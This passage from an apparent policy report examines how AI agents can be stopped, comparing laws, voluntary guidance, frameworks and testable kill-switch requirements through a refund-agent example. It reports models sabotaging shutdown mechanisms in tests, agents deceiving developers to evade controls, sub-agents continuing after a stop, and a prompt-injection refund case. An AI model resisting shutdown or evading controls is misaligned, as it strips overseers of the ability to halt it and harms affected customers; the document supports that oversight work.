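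The committee's *Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (TC260-005), issued in May 2026, come closer to addressing agents. They call on service providers to "establish emergency intervention mechanisms" and on everyone to maintain human control. Perez read a translation of the committee's official explanation, not the guidelines themselves, which may contain more detail. He describes the guidelines as non-binding.

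### American guidance for agents

The US has no federal law on how to stop an AI system. In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after an incident of a kind the bill defines. Unlike the laws in force, the bill would also require developers to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating data during a stop. Congress had not passed it by early October.

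Most federal work consists of voluntary standards and guidance. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February 2026, supports industry standards and open protocols for agents. A related project covers how agents prove their identity and get permission to act. This could help the shop determine which agent requested a refund and revoke that agent's access, but identifying an agent does not by itself stop it from acting.

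A third project may be better suited to setting numbers. In slides for a January workshop, NIST (2026) lists "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" among its projects. An overlay adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of system. Many controls contain blanks for values such as the time within which an organisation must be able to cut off remote access, and an overlay can fill in a blank for everyone who uses it. If the overlays for agents included a maximum stop time, buyers could write it into their contracts without waiting for a new law. Otherwise, each company would again choose its own.

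On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cyber security agency CISA published the most detailed federal guidance on containing agents, ten *Key Practices* for incidents during training and evaluation. The document refers to "super intelligence" or "SI", the terms the Trump administration uses in place of "artificial intelligence". It is voluntary and, according to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, expressly not legal or compliance guidance.

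Its central idea is the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that break the operator's rules or safeguards. Under the practices, organisations should prepare ways to block, contain or terminate agents rapidly. After an incident, they should shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, revoke the credentials the agents obtained and rebuild compromised environments. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that organisations should have shutdown policies for when the monitoring itself fails. For the refund agent, such a policy could stop payments when the monitor goes down, as with a policy engine that fails closed.

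The guidance also covers restarting agents after an incident, which most laws do not address. Perez, writing twelve days before the guidance was published, found no instrument that specified who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. Under the *Key Practices*, agents should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. Before that, the organisation should check that its monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The refund shop could replay its incident by giving the repaired agent the same faulty tickets and a dummy payment service.

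These instructions are useful for running a test, but they don't define a passing result. "Rapidly" could mean a second or an hour, and one successful replay shows little about how often the stop fails. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. If a court used them this way, experts for each side could still disagree about whether a stop that took five minutes was rapid.

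### Guidance written for laboratories

The *Key Practices* are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they "may also apply to deployers". In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga argues that this leaves out most of the organisations at risk. He says four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and about half of these reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time.

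One of his objections, especially important for the refund shop, is that the definition of a control incident excludes actions directed by an attacker, including through prompt injection. A €6,000 refund could count as a control incident if the agent misread €60, but not if a hidden instruction in the customer's ticket caused it, because the document classes that action as instructed. This distinction is useful to a laboratory that wants to know whether its model tends to break rules. The shop needs to stop the payment in either case, and it may not know the cause until long afterwards.

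He also objects that the document's list of layers to monitor (the model, the harness, the host and the network) omits identity, meaning the accounts and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. An AI laboratory can revoke only the credentials it controls. If the shop gave the agent a token for its payment service, the shop has to revoke that token.

The criticism goes too far in places. The article says the document names only organisations that train or test agents as its audience, despite quoting the line about deployers. The practices also cover limiting access and revoking credentials, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that they refer to a separate report on protecting identity tokens. Mitiga sells security services to the kind of company that the article considers neglected. Still, a deployer would have to work out which practices apply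 to a finished product and which apply only in a laboratory.

NIST plans to update its general guide to security incidents and develop guidance for incidents involving autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The guide may get a separate part on malfunctions and other unintended actions, which would address Anthropic's complaint that every example in the current guide begins with an attacker. The road map follows a May workshop with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can reach several services, and they wanted consistent terms for classifying incidents.

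National cyber agencies issued joint guidance on agents in May 2026, which is also advisory. A shop that follows the Australian agency's advice to seek human approval for high-impact actions still has to decide whether a €60 refund counts as high-impact.

### What an auditor would test against

An audit compares a company with a benchmark, so an audit law is only as precise as its benchmark. Illinois has an audit law, and auditors could look for a benchmark for agent controls in the state's own rules, the company's policies, or a published standard. Each of these has weaknesses as a benchmark for controls that stop an agent.

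State laws require little so far. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, including cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. An auditor could check whether the developer reported on time, which means within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt the model, so an auditor would have no requirement of that kind to check.

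Company policies are more specific on some risks, but the best-known ones barely cover this one. Perez reviewed the frontier-safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found commitments to delay or withhold development or release, but nothing on how to stop a model that is already running. An auditor could therefore find that all three companies fully comply with their policies without testing whether they can stop a running model.

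Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* of 2022 gives auditors more to check. It requires the company's developers to describe how they would roll back a system or turn off its features, and how long each change would take to reach every place where the system runs. An auditor could time the process and compare the result with the description. But the developers would still choose the time themselves, so a team that promised to stop a system within an hour and did so would do better than a team that promised to stop it within one second and took two seconds.

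Published standards are the third option. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Perez found that it mentions rollback plans and support for turning features off, but only as guidance. A certificate is therefore mainly evidence to the shop that a vendor has a managed process. ETSI EN 304 223, from one of Europe's standards organisations, sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems and includes human oversight among its principles. It mainly covers protecting AI from attack, so it is a poor fit for an agent that uses valid credentials to overpay customers. EN 18286 was the first standard to receive the presumption of conformity under the AI Act, so EN 304 223 did not have it at that point.

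Connecticut is taking a more cautious approach, with a pilot programme from 2027 to 2030. The state may approve up to five independent organisations to assess whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk. Participation is voluntary, and the results can serve as evidence only in certain private lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The assessors could develop common tests, but each could also develop its own unless the state defines what counts as successfully stopping an agent.

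The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 has the same weakness. It calls for each company to have four layers of scrutiny, including an independent external auditor or evaluator, but contains no provision on halting a system.

### What stopped harmful systems in practice

Perez also studied how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, which contained 1,480 incidents. He developed his categories from 80 of them and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the remaining 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. After removing 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental role, he had 1,213.

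In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. A company's own decision, a regulator, a court or a service provider accounted for most of the remaining 241 cases:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as withdrawing the product | 76 |
| An order by a regulator or other government body | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
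| An automatic or built-in technical stop | 32 |

Perez also used the models to assess whether a stop would have been possible. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used one that was available. In the other 632, a stop was feasible but something was missing, which Perez classified as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. He concludes that a lack of authority is usually the main obstacle to stopping harmful AI.

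His data on agents suggest the opposite. Agentic systems, which he defines as those that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, account for 120 of the incidents. The system was stopped in 32% of these cases, compared with 18% for systems that aren't agentic. When a stop was feasible but absent, the missing element was technical in 30 cases and legal in only five. This supports requiring companies to build working stops, because the authority to order a halt is of little use if nobody can carry it out.

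### Limits of the incident data

The 80% figure is not a failure rate for stop mechanisms, because a database of harms mostly misses the occasions when a stop worked so well that nobody reported anything. Perez's rules also don't count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm is already complete. For example, a security robot in a shopping mall knocked into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the incident counts as having no stop. His feasibility categories also don't show how many attempted stops failed, which is what a buyer of a kill switch would most want to know.

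The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents (Cohen's kappa 0.46), but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60% (kappa 0.32). Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. He had deliberately chosen difficult cases, so the error rate across the whole set is probably lower. He registered his procedure before resolving the disagreements and settled most doubtful cases against his own argument. Settling them the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86%.

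The finding about missing legal authority is the least secure. Perez's rules automatically classify harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. When he switched 78 cases in which this rule had settled a disagreement from legal to technical, the legal share fell from 80% to 68%. But the models had also applied the rule on their own, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those counted as technical, the legal share would fall to about 41%. A reader who thinks platforms lack reliable technology for detecting deepfakes could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from the same incidents.

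The data also contain very little about agents like the one at the refund shop. Of the 30 technical gaps among agentic systems, half involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. The May snapshot predates the attack on Hugging Face by two months. Six incidents are too few to establish how fast a software agent has to be stopped, so a law that sets a stop time for these agents will need evidence from trials and drills.

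## Whether a framework for thinking can replace a technical standard

Companies are deploying agents without waiting for such trials, and most of the guidance available to them consists of frameworks. A framework can help the refund shop work out which controls its agent needs, but the shop would use a technical standard to check whether a control passes a test. Supporters of frameworks may be right that a company that thinks through its own risks will choose better controls than a committee could prescribe, but a shop with a well-chosen stop mechanism still has to find out whether the mechanism works.

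### What three frameworks leave to their users

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Tabassi, 2023) is voluntary and intended for organisations of any size in any sector. It has four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (identify what could go wrong in this setting), measure, and manage. One item under "manage", as paraphrased in Speeki's *The loss of control problem*, is that a company needs mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. The kill switches from Microsoft, MuleSoft and Okta would all fit that description.

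NIST also states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because the acceptable level of risk depends on the context. Users can adapt the framework to their own setting by writing a profile based on their requirements, risk tolerance and resources. Two shops with the same refund agent could therefore write different profiles and both be using the framework correctly. *AAGATE* (2025), which proposes a software platform for applying the framework, describes the framework as supplying the "what" and "why" of governance without prescribing the technical means.

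Singapore's framework is more specific. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and technology regulator, reached version 1.5 in May. It suggests four triggers for human approval:

| Trigger | Examples from the framework | Possible use at the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Editing sensitive data, actions that may create liability | A refund for a kettle that injured someone |
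| Irreversible action | Deleting data permanently, sending messages, making payments | Every refund and every email |
| Unusual behaviour | Opening a database outside the agent's work | A refund larger than the order |
| Limit set by the user | Purchases above a chosen amount | Refunds above €100 |

Taken literally, the second trigger would send all 600 daily refunds to the manager. But elsewhere the framework describes agents that need approval only at critical steps, such as a payment "above a predefined amount". The shop could cite the framework to justify checking every refund or only the large ones, and it would have to choose the threshold itself.

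Some of the advice is precise enough to test. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when the approval system fails, for instance because no supervisor is reachable. An assessor could disconnect the manager's screen and see whether refunds above the threshold still go out. The advice on auditing approvals is less precise. IMDA says organisations should track how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, as possible signs of approval fatigue, but it gives no figure for either. Each organisation decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

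Two of the framework's case studies show how differently users can apply it. Dayos, an automation company, scores each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and may not handle the remaining 10%. Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, lets a user permanently approve a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) for a project, though it asks again if a later command looks suspicious. Both arrangements may suit their settings, but Dayos considers every action in its automated tier reversible, including password resets. A reset that lets an impostor into an account can expose private data, and that exposure can't be undone.

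The third framework, the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, comes from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and extends NIST's framework to agents. It leaves most of the design to its users, despite the word "standards" in its title. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the profile defines six autonomy levels, L0 to L5, and calls for emergency shutdown at the top two. Shutdown should be automatic when an agent goes beyond its authorised scope or crosses a risk threshold, with a manual method as a last resort. The organisation should also prevent the agent from circumventing the shutdown, and should investigate the cause before restarting the agent.

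This is the fullest treatment of how to stop an agent in the three frameworks, but organisations must still write their own shutdown protocols and decide when a partial shutdown is enough. The profile acknowledges that people use the terms for agents inconsistently and that many techniques for measuring risk are underdeveloped. Both problems make it harder for two organisations to arrive at the same protocol.

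### The Stanford critique

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) calls Berkeley's profile the most comprehensive public framework for managing the risks of agents, but argues that the profile's controls are designed as if the problems it identifies did not exist.

The article first criticises the profile's use of human checkpoints. The profile suggests triggering a review after a set period of unsupervised activity or a set number of calls to other software. If the refund shop set the limit at 100 refunds, the agent could send 99 wrong ones before anyone looked. The article recommends approval before each sensitive action instead, which would be better for large refunds. But it overstates its case when it claims that agents don't act in discrete steps where a checkpoint would fit. The harness sends each refund as a separate tool call, which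 an approval gate can hold. According to PPC Land, the profile also recommends human approval of external communications and validation of an agent's plans before execution, so some of its checks happen before the agent acts.

The article also objects that the profile recommends protecting the kill switch from the agent without explaining how. This omission is serious because the profile itself cites evidence that models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 tests. The profile partly answers the objection by advising that agents whose reasoning is not transparent enough be treated as untrusted and restricted from outside. If the kill switch is at a gateway that the agent has no credentials to change, stopping the agent doesn't depend on its cooperation.

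The third objection is the most useful for the refund shop. The article argues that the profile treats shutdown as stopping a single agent, although that agent may already have started others and given them credentials. As the three refunds in progress showed, stopping the main agent can leave its sub-agents still issuing refunds. A requirement therefore has to specify what must stop as well as how fast. The article also criticises fixed permissions, because an agent's tools and tasks can change while it runs, and recommends checking each action when the agent attempts it.

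The article offers a catalogue of 48 controls in place of the profile's. Its author compiled the catalogue and so has an interest in promoting it. The controls include a kill switch with "immediate stop capability" and a log, a rollback control, and a limiter on how much the agent spends and how often it acts. These are more specific than advice to plan for shutdown, but the article doesn't define "immediate" or describe a test. AWS likewise advises customers to implement "immediate system shutdown capabilities". Two vendors could follow either recommendation even if one's product stops an agent in one second and the other's takes ten minutes.

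### The case for frameworks

A framework appeals mainly because it can fit different settings. Stability Solutions, another of IMDA's case studies, runs 26 internal agents with broad access to company information. Its first agent for outsiders has a separate, restricted memory, and employees vet messages before they reach it. Applying those restrictions to the internal agents would make them much less useful, while giving the agent for outsiders the same access as the others could expose trade secrets. Agents that face different risks need different limits, but they can still share a definition of what it means for an agent to be stopped.

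A framework can also be revised faster than a standard. Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies and adds newer payment protocols and risks from multi-agent systems. In March 2024, Pouget and Zuhdi warned in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* that AI standards were incomplete and immature, and the Act's first harmonised standard appeared more than two and a half years later. A standard that specified how agents connect to payment services might have been out of date by the time it was published. But a limit on how long refunds may continue after a stop command would not need rewriting each time the connection changed.

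An early standard could also lock in a poor design. If regulators had required a kill switch inside every harness, vendors might have neglected better stops at the gateway. But companies can become locked in without a standard too. Hsu and colleagues observe that commercial tools for governing agents each use their own data formats, which entrenches the differences between them. They warn that if a serious incident forces regulators to act before a shared framework exists, the response is likely to be crude.

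Finally, supporters hope that frameworks will discourage box-ticking, because users have to think about their own risks. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* argues that NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 already provide the structure companies need, and that the hard part is applying it. It recommends that permissions be "revocable in real time". A company could tick that box with a switch like Okta's manual routine, which leaves old tokens working. Microsoft's self-assessment against NIST's framework had a similar weakness, because it checked for features rather than results.

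### The case for standards

Standards make products comparable. Hsu and colleagues find that NIST's framework has no metric, threshold or benchmark, so complying with it doesn't show how reliable an agent is. The vocabulary for autonomy is also inconsistent. In a scale by Morris and colleagues, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), level 2 is an AI "consultant" that takes on a substantial role only when a person calls on it. In the scale that Liu and colleagues adopted, level 3 is also called "consultant", but the term refers to the user, whom the agent asks for advice while leading the work. A buyer who ordered a "consultant-level" agent could therefore receive one that is much more independent than intended.

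A shared test environment makes results comparable, but it will differ from the one in which a company uses its agent. Hsu and colleagues therefore report benchmark results separately from tests in a bank's own systems. The shop would want benchmark results for choosing a vendor and tests in its own systems for checking the product after installation.

A precise requirement is also easier to enforce. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that a risk framework for agents must turn its principles into enforceable mechanisms and set explicit limits on autonomy. A regulator can more easily prove that an agent kept issuing refunds for a minute after a stop command than that a company failed to think hard enough about its risks. But a regulator may also enforce a fixed limit where it does harm. A requirement to stop within five seconds suits refunds, but an agent halfway through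 changing a hospital's medication records may need longer to leave them in a safe state.

A framework's advice can itself depend on a shared measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate their reliability. Unless vendors measure reliability in the same way, an agent could gain more freedom because its vendor used an easier test.

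Small firms have particular reason to want clear requirements. Pouget and Zuhdi argue that unclear requirements in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the resulting costs fell disproportionately on small and medium-sized companies. Under the AI Act, each provider has to judge what makes human oversight "effective", and a standard could settle much of that. The refund shop could then buy a product that had passed a known test instead of hiring someone to analyse every threat. But a standard can also burden small firms if large companies write it or testing is expensive. A stop test against a dummy payment service is comparatively cheap, since the 299 trials calculated earlier would take about a day.

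Shared tests let buyers reuse an assessor's work. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, AIUC-1, a standard for agents, contains safeguards that a third party can verify. Vendors may design for a shared test and neglect everything else, so Hsu and colleagues propose hidden scenarios that change over time.

Pouget and Zuhdi raise a harder objection, that precise standards are difficult to write for harms such as discrimination or invasion of privacy. Assessors may disagree about whether an agent treated a customer unfairly, but they can count how many refunds reached the payment service.

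### Rules, open-ended norms and management plans

Legal scholars have debated a similar choice for decades, but they use the word "standard" differently. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow calls a precise norm a "rule" and an open-ended one a "standard". A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at "excessive speed" is a standard. A technical standard with a five-second limit would therefore be a rule in Kaplow's sense.

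Kaplow's distinction turns on when someone gives the norm its content. Lawmakers do most of the work on a rule in advance, while a court works out what an open-ended norm requires after the event. Rules cost more to write, but people can find out more cheaply what they require and courts can apply them more cheaply. A rule is therefore more attractive when the same question comes up often. In simplified form, it is cheaper overall if

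*n* > *D* / (*b* − *a*),

where *n* is the number of cases, *D* the extra cost of writing the rule, and *a* and *b* the costs of handling each case under the rule and under the open-ended norm. Suppose it costs €2 million more to write a precise requirement for stopping payments, and that this cuts the cost of each assessment from €6,000 to €1,000. The requirement pays for itself after 400 assessments. Thousands of shops could have the same question about their refund agents, but perhaps only a few operators will ever need to know how to halt an agent that balances a power grid.

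Unlike Kaplow's open-ended norms, the requirements in voluntary frameworks may not become any clearer with years of use. A court eventually decides what "excessive speed" means, and later drivers can learn from its decision, but nobody has to decide whether the refund shop applied NIST's framework well. That could change if courts or contracts began to treat a framework as the benchmark for reasonable care.

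*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three ways for a government to regulate companies. It can require a technology, a level of performance, or a planning process in which companies analyse their own risks and decide how to control them. Food safety rules often take the third form, requiring producers to identify hazards in their processes and monitor the critical points.

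| Form | Works best when | Version for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Companies are similar enough for one solution to suit them all | "Install a kill switch in the harness" |
| Performance | Regulators can measure the result at reasonable cost | "No new refund more than five seconds after the stop command" |
| Management | Companies differ and the result is hard to measure | "Identify how the agent could harm customers, and plan controls" |

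Agents vary too much for the first form to work well. The second suits stopping a payment, because someone can measure the result, and the third suits the many harms that nobody can yet measure. So whether a framework can replace a standard can differ between parts of the same agent.

Coglianese and Lazer add that management-based regulation depends on companies having a reason to plan well, either their own interests or outside scrutiny. The refund shop loses money when its agent overpays customers, so it has a good reason to look for that fault. If the agent wrongly refuses refunds, the shop saves money and the customers lose it. A voluntary framework might therefore work well for the first fault and badly for the second.

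### Levels and tests for automated cars

Driving automation has a shared vocabulary and testable requirements, in separate documents. The vocabulary comes from SAE J3016, published by the engineering association SAE International, which defines six levels from 0 (no sustained automation) to 5 (the car drives itself anywhere a person could). At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but a person must take over when asked. At Level 4, it can reach a safe state without human help. Liu and colleagues cite the scale as an example of how levels can provide a basis for regulation and industry practice.

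J3016 bases a feature's level on what its manufacturer designed it to do and doesn't set a minimum standard of driving, so two Level 3 cars may brake at different times in the same situation. UN Regulation 157 sets such requirements for one function, automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself within its lane. The UN body that adopted it in 2020 presented it as the first binding international regulation on Level 3 automation.

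The regulation specifies what happens when the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. The car must begin slowing to a stop, no earlier than ten seconds after the request, and normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It must also store a record of events such as takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must under stated conditions avoid a collision when the time to impact is longer than

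*t* = *v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. If the car is approaching the other vehicle at 10 metres per second, this comes to about 1.2 seconds. Testers on a track can reproduce the manoeuvre and see whether the cars collide.

| Task | SAE J3016 | UN Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a robotaxi and a lane-keeping system in the same terms | Yes | No, it covers only lane keeping |
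| Classify a feature that nobody has built yet | Yes | No |
| Decide whether a car responded correctly to a cut-in | No | Yes |
| Give an authority grounds to refuse approval | No | Yes |

The regulation left room for the technology to develop. It first limited lane keeping to 60 kilometres an hour, but a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 and permitted automatic lane changes. It also requires an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, so it combines a planning duty with performance tests.

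Regulators of agents could copy the narrow scope of vehicle standards as well as their numbers. Hsu and colleagues note that agents can take a far wider range of actions than a vehicle carrying passengers between two points. A general test for "safe agents" would be as unmanageable as a test for safe vehicles of every kind, but a test of whether a control stops outgoing payments would be about as specific as a test of whether a car stays in its lane.

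### Fixing the result and leaving the design free

A middle course between a framework and a fully prescribed design is to standardise vocabulary, interfaces, required performance and test methods, and let vendors choose how their products work. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company among IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that caps the total bank transfer, and protected hardware blocks anything beyond the agent's authority. Another company could enforce the same cap with ordinary software at a gateway. An assessor could test both by having each agent propose a transfer one euro above the cap.

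Hsu and colleagues take a similar approach with their Agent Reliability Profile. It standardises how a bank describes an agent and states claims that tests can prove false, but it doesn't standardise the controls. For example, a bank might claim that no agent built on a shared platform can move money without approval, which one counterexample would refute. They describe SAFR, a reference model from Singapore's financial regulator, as more prescriptive about controls that check an agent's authority before each action.

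The proposal hasn't yet passed its first test, which is for two institutions to describe the same deployment in the same words. Hsu and colleagues expect disagreement about the vocabulary and include points at which to abandon parts of the programme if they cost too much or don't help anyone make decisions. Vendors' freedom of design is also limited, because every vendor must build a way to receive a shared stop command.

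### A stop requirement that an assessor can test

"Has a kill switch" can become a requirement with four parts. For the refund agent, it might read as follows:

| Part | Requirement | How an assessor checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | No new refund request reaches the payment service more than five seconds after the operator presses stop | Compare the time of the click with the payment service's own records |
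| Scope | The stop covers the main agent, its sub-agents and every tool that can give away money, including store credit | Start sub-agents, queue payments through each tool, then press stop |
| Record of unfinished actions | Within a minute, the operator receives a list of refunds that are paid, accepted but unpaid, or never sent | Compare the list with the payment service's records |
| Drill | The operator on shift uses the stop every three months and after any change to the model, harness or tools | Run an unannounced drill with a dummy payment service while refunds are in progress |

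One vendor could meet this requirement by closing the gateway and another by revoking every token. MuleSoft's switch would probably fail if the harness had refunds queued, and Okta's manual routine would fail if an old token kept working for more than five seconds.

The time limit makes a large difference. In the fault described earlier, the agent sends 60 wrong refunds a minute at €50 each, so the shop loses €50 a second. Two products can both be described as having a kill switch even if one stops the agent in five seconds and the other takes ten minutes. After the operator presses the button, the shop would lose another €250 with the first and €30,000 with the second.

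The shop can derive the limit from the loss it is willing to accept:

*t* = *L* / (*r* × *v*),

where *L* is the tolerable loss after the command, *r* the number of refunds per second and *v* the value of each. With a tolerable loss of €250 and one €50 refund a second, *t* is five seconds. If the faulty agent could send €200 refunds at the same rate, the shop would need a stop within 1.25 seconds. A framework can help the shop choose *L* and imagine the fault, because these depend on its business. The standard has to define when the clock starts and what counts as a refund, or vendors' figures for *t* won't be comparable.

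### What the test would miss

The test starts timing when the operator presses stop, so it doesn't measure how long the agent ran before anyone noticed the fault. If noticing took 20 minutes, the shop would already have lost €60,000, and a five-second stop would add only €250. Cutting the stop time to one second would barely change the total. The shop would gain more from an automatic spending limit that stops the agent at €2,000, which needs a separate test.

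The scope clause covers only the tools that someone thought to list. If a developer later gives the agent a tool for issuing discount codes, the old results don't show whether the stop covers it. Requiring a new drill after each change helps only if the developer reports the change. A product might also detect the dummy payment service and behave differently with the real one. Repeated trials have the weaknesses already described for the 299.

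The test also doesn't cover the harder decisions that come later. It doesn't establish whether the operator should have stopped the agent, how quickly honest customers received their refunds afterwards, or whether the shop had fixed the fault before restarting. An agent that wrongly refused every refund would pass all the trials, because it would never send the payment service a request.
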